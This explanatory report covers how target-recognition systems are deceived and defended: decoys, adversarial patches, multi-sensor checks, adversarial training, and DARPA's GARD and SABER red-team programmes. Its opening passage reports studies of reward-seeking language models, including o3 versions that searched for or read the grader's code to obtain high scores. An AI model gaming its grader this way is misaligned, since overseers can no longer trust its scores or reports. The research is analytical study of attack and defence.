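The documents' effect grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues caution that this is a single training run, that most of the tasks were short and that the extra training may have changed the models in other ways. They had first tested the method on models built to favour a known party. It usually identified the right party, but in three of four sets of tasks it found that a model built to favour users slightly favoured the grader.

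The basic problem is the same as in target recognition. Two things occurred together in training, and researchers had to separate them to find out which one the system followed. They can do this for a radar network by putting a vehicle on unfamiliar ground, and for a language model by reversing the preferences. Højmark and colleagues compare reward-seeking to a network that was meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken them.

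The analogy with language models breaks down because a language model can represent the process that scores it. The grass around a tank is unrelated to how the network is graded, and a fixed classifier applies the same rule in testing and in war. A language model that follows its grader may behave differently when it detects no grader, or when it concludes that the grader rewards something else.

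Such a model can also act on the measurement itself. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the saved versions of o3 looked for or read the grader's code in up to a third of the samples. If a model uses what it finds to get a high score for bad work, it deceives the grader, much like the soldiers who put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks to satisfy the American rule for counting kills.

Retraining is also less likely to help with a reward-seeking model. Images of the same vehicles on many kinds of ground make the ground useless as a clue, and training with a few misplaced coins taught the game-playing agent to look for the coin. Both remedies work because they separate the proxy from the intended target while the training signal still depends on the target. For a reward-seeking model, the proxy is the training signal itself. If the model correctly predicts what the grader will approve,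 it earns a high reward on every new task developers add, so training on more varied tasks may not replace it with a model that does what they intended.

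## Ways to make a target specification harder to exploit

A specification includes the rules, labels, training data and tests that define what a system should pick out, and engineers can change any of them to make deception harder. Whether a change helps depends on the gap the deceiver is using. For example, more varied training images may narrow a learning gap, but only new information can narrow an observation gap. Engineers have six main remedies, and each leaves a deceiver some way around it.

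### Choosing features that are hard to shed or copy

The most direct way to narrow a design gap is to choose a better proxy feature, one that is hard for a real target to lose and hard for a decoy to imitate. Propeller noise met only the first condition, because an escort had to slow down to lose it, but clashing pipes could easily imitate it. Speed is a better feature for recognising jet-powered drones, because a foam decoy cannot keep up with a Geran-4, and a Geran-4 that slowed down would lose the benefit of its jet engine.

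*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against patches, which are computed patterns that cover part of a person or object. Most of the defences try to find the patch and blank it out before the image reaches the detector. The researchers also tested the defences with *adaptive attacks*, which are new patches computed using full knowledge of each defence. One defence looked for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and a smoother patch got past it while still fooling the detector. Jedi looked for disordered detail in the image, and Zmask looked for unusually strong responses inside the network. Patches seem to need these properties, and suppressing them also weakened the patch, so adaptive attacks gained little against these two defences.

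However, a feature that is hard to fake may still be a poor way to tell two things apart. Jedi and Zmask did not do especially well against ordinary patches. Without a defence, the patches cut average precision for detecting people to 31%, averaged over 11 detectors. Jedi raised it to 59% and Zmask to 57%, while the best defence, NutNet, raised it to 77%.

Features can also become cheaper to copy, as when the Luneburg lens gave small foam drones the radar echo of a larger one. The sensor also has to be able to measure the feature. A howitzer's weight is hard to shed and expensive to copy, but a drone's camera cannot measure it. The camera can see the ruts a heavy gun leaves in soft ground, but a crew can imitate those with a shovel.

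### Combining sensors

Suppose a camera and a thermal sensor each accept 20% of decoys and 90% of real targets, and the system requires both to accept. If fooling one sensor makes a decoy no more likely to fool the other, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of decoys pass. If a single trick fools both, 20% pass. When each sensor accepts a share *p* of decoys, the share that passes both is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two results, from 0 for independent sensors to 1 for sensors that always agree. At *p* = 0.2, a correlation of 0.5 triples the share of decoys that pass, from 4% to 12%.

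The second sensor also rejects some real targets. If its errors on real targets are independent of the camera's, the two together accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them. The table shows the average result for 10 real targets and 30 decoys.

| Rule | Real targets accepted | Decoys accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Both sensors, independent | 8.1 | 1.2 | 87% |
| Both sensors, one trick fools both | 8.1 | 6 | 57% |
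| Either sensor, independent | 9.9 | 10.8 | 48% |

If one trick fools both sensors, adding the second makes the system slightly worse, because it loses real targets and stops no decoys.

Requiring two sensors to agree also makes camouflage easier, because a target only has to hide from one of them. Suppose each sensor independently accepts 90% of real targets, and a cover cuts the thermal sensor's rate to 10%. The pair then accepts only 9% of real targets. A system that required only one sensor to accept would still find 91%, but a decoy would then have to fool only one sensor.

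Sensors that work on different physical principles are harder to fool at the same time. *SoK* (2022), a survey of security in self-driving cars, describes a study in which comparing camera and laser detections caught attacks aimed at both sensors at once. But different sensors can share a weakness if the detector learns from the same examples for all of them. The detector that combined laser, colour and thermal data missed nearly everyone lying down when its training data left out that pose.

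Vehicles that share their detections can also check one another. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tests a way for them to notice when one vehicle reports an invented object or leaves out a real one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of attacks from normal behaviour, the method scored between 0.94 and 0.99 when the attacker altered three objects. Attacks that altered only one object were harder to detect, with scores between 0.80 and 0.97.

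A single camera can get some of the same benefit by moving. In *Embodied Active Defense* (2024), patches on billboards lowered a detector's mean average precision from 47% to between 31% and 34%, and looking from more viewpoints raised it to 39%. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) reports that a later version failed when a patch covered the most important part of the object. The system kept identifying a green doll as broccoli when a patch hid the doll's face.

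### Training against deception

*Adversarial training* puts deceptive examples into the training itself. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss. Adversarial training instead looks for

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of *L*( *f*(*x* + δ; θ), *y* ) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, *f* is the network, θ is its parameters and *L* is the loss. Δ is the set of changes the developers expect a deceiver could make, such as any patch below a certain size. For each training image, the developers' software searches Δ for the change δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered image. It then repeats the process.

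A network trained this way has to stop relying on features that a deceiver can reverse, even useful ones. Suppose texture identifies tanks 98% of the time and shape 90%, and a deceiver can reverse the texture but not the shape. Switching from texture to shape raises accuracy under attack from 2% to 90% but lowers accuracy without an attack from 98% to 90%.

The loss of accuracy can be larger in practice. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, cite earlier work in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by up to 20% and a detector's mean average precision by 36%. When they tried the method on 780 aerial photographs of a street, it was unstable and did badly in every test.

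The researchers instead trained the detector on images of cars with patches of random pixels pasted onto them. Their main measure was the detector's average confidence that a car was present, with 0.5 as the usual threshold for reporting one. Against patches computed with full knowledge of the detector, this training raised average confidence only from 0.14 to 0.25.

Adversarial training prepares a network for changes in Δ, but an opponent may choose a change outside Δ. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on a large collection of patches, then tested them on two patterns outside the collection. The table shows average precision on people before and after retraining.

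| Defence | AdvCloak pattern | AdvTshirt pattern |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4% → 71% | 34% → 64% |
| Adyolo | 18% → 22% | 8% → 38% |
| NAPGuard | 52% → 73% | 50% → 71% |

Adyolo, which uses adversarial training, gained only 4 points on one of the patterns. The other results were much better, but both new patterns were computed patches, so the tests provide little evidence about foliage, netting or a cardboard box.

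A defence can also work less well on unfamiliar scenes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested the patch detector NAPGuard on high-resolution street scenes, where its average precision was 50% lower than on the photographs it had trained on.

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed, but an enemy can exceed those limits. Zheng and colleagues tested two such defences, whose proofs hold only up to a certain size and number of patches. With one patch in the image, the two defences scored between 69% and 71%, compared with 86% to 87% for NutNet, which has no proof.

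### Reducing the influence of the background

Developers can discourage a network from using the ground around a vehicle by hiding that ground during training. Wang and colleagues blacked out everything outside the labelled boxes around the cars. This raised the detector's confidence under attack from 0.25 to 0.59, but average precision on unattacked images fell from 100% to 64% because the detector began to report cars all over the background. Masking had created a new shortcut, because anything that was not black in the training images belonged to a car. Mixing the original photographs back in restored average precision to 100% and raised confidence under attack to 0.62.

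The method also worked with printed patches on the roofs of real cars. The detector's average confidence was 0.75, compared with 0.38 for a detector with ordinary additional training on the same street. But with motion blur and no patch, its confidence was only 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary detector, which is a serious drawback for a camera on a moving drone.

Most of these tests used a fixed camera, so the training and test images showed the same street. Those tests do not show how well the detector would work somewhere new. In Shaya's radar tests, hiding the ground recovered only a small part of the accuracy that networks lost in new scenes.

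Developers can paste a cut-out of each vehicle onto images of many kinds of ground, so that the ground no longer indicates the label. The result has to look realistic, or the network may learn to recognise the edges of the cut-out.

*Causal regularisation* leaves the images alone and changes the training loss. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, apply it to radar images. It starts from a formula for what the label would be if the vehicle's appearance had no connection with its surroundings:

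*P*(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ *P*(*Y* | *X*, *Fᵢ*) *P*(*Fᵢ*)

*Y* is the label, *X* is the vehicle's features, and each *Fᵢ* is a condition that may influence the answer. "Do" means that someone sets *X* deliberately instead of observing it.

Suppose a certain shape is a tank with probability 0.9 on grass and 0.5 on concrete. Grass appears in half of all images but in 90% of those with this shape. Averaging over the images with this shape gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. To keep the answer from depending on how often the shape appeared on grass, the formula uses the overall share of grass instead, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

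Dong and colleagues divide the network's own features into groups instead of listing kinds of ground. They give each group equal weight in the formula and add a module that should strengthen the vehicle's features and weaken the background's. They report that this improved existing networks on MSTAR, but a higher score there does not show that a network has stopped using the background. The module also needs some way to tell vehicle from ground. If it learns only from the labels, the ground may appear just as useful as the vehicle.

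Training a detector to ignore the ground around a target can make decoys more effective, because the detector might not notice that a decoy lacks the footpaths and tracks that mark a real position.

### Declining to classify unfamiliar objects

Developers can also have a system abstain when an input does not resemble its training data, which they can test by measuring how far the image's features are from those of the nearest training images. A low confidence score is not a reliable warning, because a network can give a high score to something unlike anything in its training data.

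If a weapon holds fire whenever it abstains from classifying an object, an enemy can protect a target by making it look strange. A striped truck, for example, would not need to resemble anything else. Flares exploited a similar weakness in the simulated missiles that rejected anything emitting ultraviolet.

The system could refer unfamiliar objects to an analyst instead, but an enemy can produce more of them than the analyst can check. Suppose the system normally refers 50 objects an hour and the analyst can check 60. If the enemy adds 200 unfamiliar objects in an hour, the analyst can check only 60 of the 250, or 24%.

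A related problem appeared when Zheng and colleagues compared patch defences. One of them, PAD, removes regions that look out of place. It did well on digital images, but in photographs of printed patches it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them, so the detector missed them. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* found that PAD also mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches. PAD does not abstain, but any rule that discards unusual things will discard some real targets.

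### Asking a person to confirm

A person who checks each proposed target can catch mistakes that only a machine would make. Matt Turek, then deputy director of DARPA's information office, said in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024) that a patch might make software mistake a tank for a school bus. A person with a clear view would rarely make that mistake.

A person who sees only the drone's picture may be misled by it too. Suppose the software accepts 20% of mannequins as targets. An operator with a separate report from a scout might accept a fifth of those, so 4% of all mannequins would pass both checks. An operator with a few seconds to look at the same grainy picture might accept four-fifths, so 16% would pass. Time also matters. In Ollikka and colleagues' tests, people lost their advantage over the networks when they saw each picture only briefly.

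Confirmation also does nothing for targets that the machine misses, because the software never asks the operator about them.

The operator may also lose contact with the drone. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes drones that use AI to complete a mission when electronic warfare cuts off human control. An enemy could therefore jam the link and show the drone a decoy at the same time, so that no operator could correct the software's choice of target.

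### Testing by opponents who can invent tricks

Ordinary tests do not show how any of these remedies would fare against an enemy. Checking a model only in normal conditions gives "no evidence of how it behaves once an adversary is actively present", according to *White paper* (2026), a paper on bringing civilian research into defence. The Marines who approached DARPA's robot provided a better test because nobody told them which tricks to use.

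Published defences have often failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of how the defence works. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an attack that reduced one defended image classifier to 0% accuracy. *SoK* found that researchers had tried adaptive attacks on only three of eight defences for self-driving cars.

The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. Wang and colleagues varied their attack in several ways. Starting the search from a random pattern instead of an existing patch cut their detector's average confidence from 0.62 to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. Another tester might find an even stronger attack.

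DARPA has set up two programmes to improve such testing. In 2019 it announced one of them, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which sought defences against broad categories of attack. According to DARPA (2019), existing defences protected only against specific attacks that their designers had defined beforehand.

Many of GARD's public results are tools for other researchers. DARPA's *GARD* lists a virtual testbed called Armory, a software toolbox of attacks and defences, a set of images of physical patches, and sample defences to practise on. Testers can change Armory's scenarios to see whether a defence works against a range of attacks, according to DARPA (2021). Turek said that GARD had also built state-of-the-art defences and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office, but he cited no success rates. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in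 fiscal year 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

GARD's tests still fell short of battlefield conditions. In its seventh evaluation, researchers digitally pasted patches onto images from a driving simulator, according to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024). The patches were not part of the simulated scene, so the simulator did not apply the scene's lighting and shadows to them.

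The later programme, SABER, tests complete vehicles and drones. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers in earlier demonstrations mostly worked in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings.

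SABER's attackers, the *red team*, can combine physical objects, computed patterns, hacking and electronic warfare. They first try to slow a self-driving ground vehicle, and later to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian, the Army officer who manages the programme, said that testers had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

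Bastian's plan scores the red team by

*R* = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a standard scale, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. If the attack halves a vehicle's speed, *P* is 0.5. With *T* = 0.4, *C* = 0.3 and equal weights, the weighted average is 0.4, so *R* is 1/0.4, or 2.5. A quick, cheap attack, such as the Marines' cardboard box, can therefore score higher than an elaborate one that does slightly more damage.

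No results from SABER are public, and some may stay classified. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. GovernmentContracts.us' *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates one award to 1 February. The plan allows four months of preparation, followed by nine months of tests on ground vehicles. Counting from February, those tests would end around March 2027, and the drone tests would come later.

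### Whether better training can close the gap

Some results suggest that more data and better models could eventually make deception much harder. Zheng and colleagues say the defences failed against natural-looking patches because the training data contained too few of them. Training on their larger collection raised average precision by about 15 percentage points on average, and SAC improved from 4% to 71% on a pattern it had never trained on. Stein and colleagues' detector also recognised real camouflaged vehicles better after training on generated ones.

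Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, expected opponents to keep finding new tricks. In Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, he described attack and defence as a "game of cat and mouse". He did not think one defence could be perfect forever, since that had never happened in cybersecurity. He wanted developers to share tools so that each new defence would spread quickly.

Turek doubted in 2024 that larger models and more data would guarantee human-level intelligence, and said that the US government had too little data of its own to train the most advanced systems. General models have improved greatly since then, but photographs edited by Fang and colleagues still fooled multimodal models in 2026.

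A detector can keep improving and still fail against the next trick, so it matters whether each new trick costs the deceiver more than the last. Suppose each trick saves the deceiver $100,000 before the other side retrains its detector. If the first trick costs $10,000 and the cost doubles with each new one, the fifth costs $160,000 and is not worth trying. If the cost stays at $10,000, each new trick still saves the deceiver more than it costs.

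Zheng and colleagues' results offer some evidence that defences make detectors harder to fool, because the patches that were harder for defences to detect were also less effective. On undefended detectors, three ordinary kinds of patch cut average precision on people to between 34% and 44%, while two natural-looking kinds, which are harder for defences to detect, cut it only to between 71% and 73%. When NutNet protected the detectors, average precision was 81% with the natural-looking patches and between 68% and 80% with the ordinary ones.

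Simple tricks may not get more expensive in this way. A second pattern of stripes takes about as much paint as the first, and image generators have made it easier to design camouflage that matches its surroundings. The deceiver also has to find out whether a trick works. The Marines learned at once whether the robot had detected them, but a truck crew that survives a journey cannot tell whether the stripes fooled a drone or whether there was no drone.
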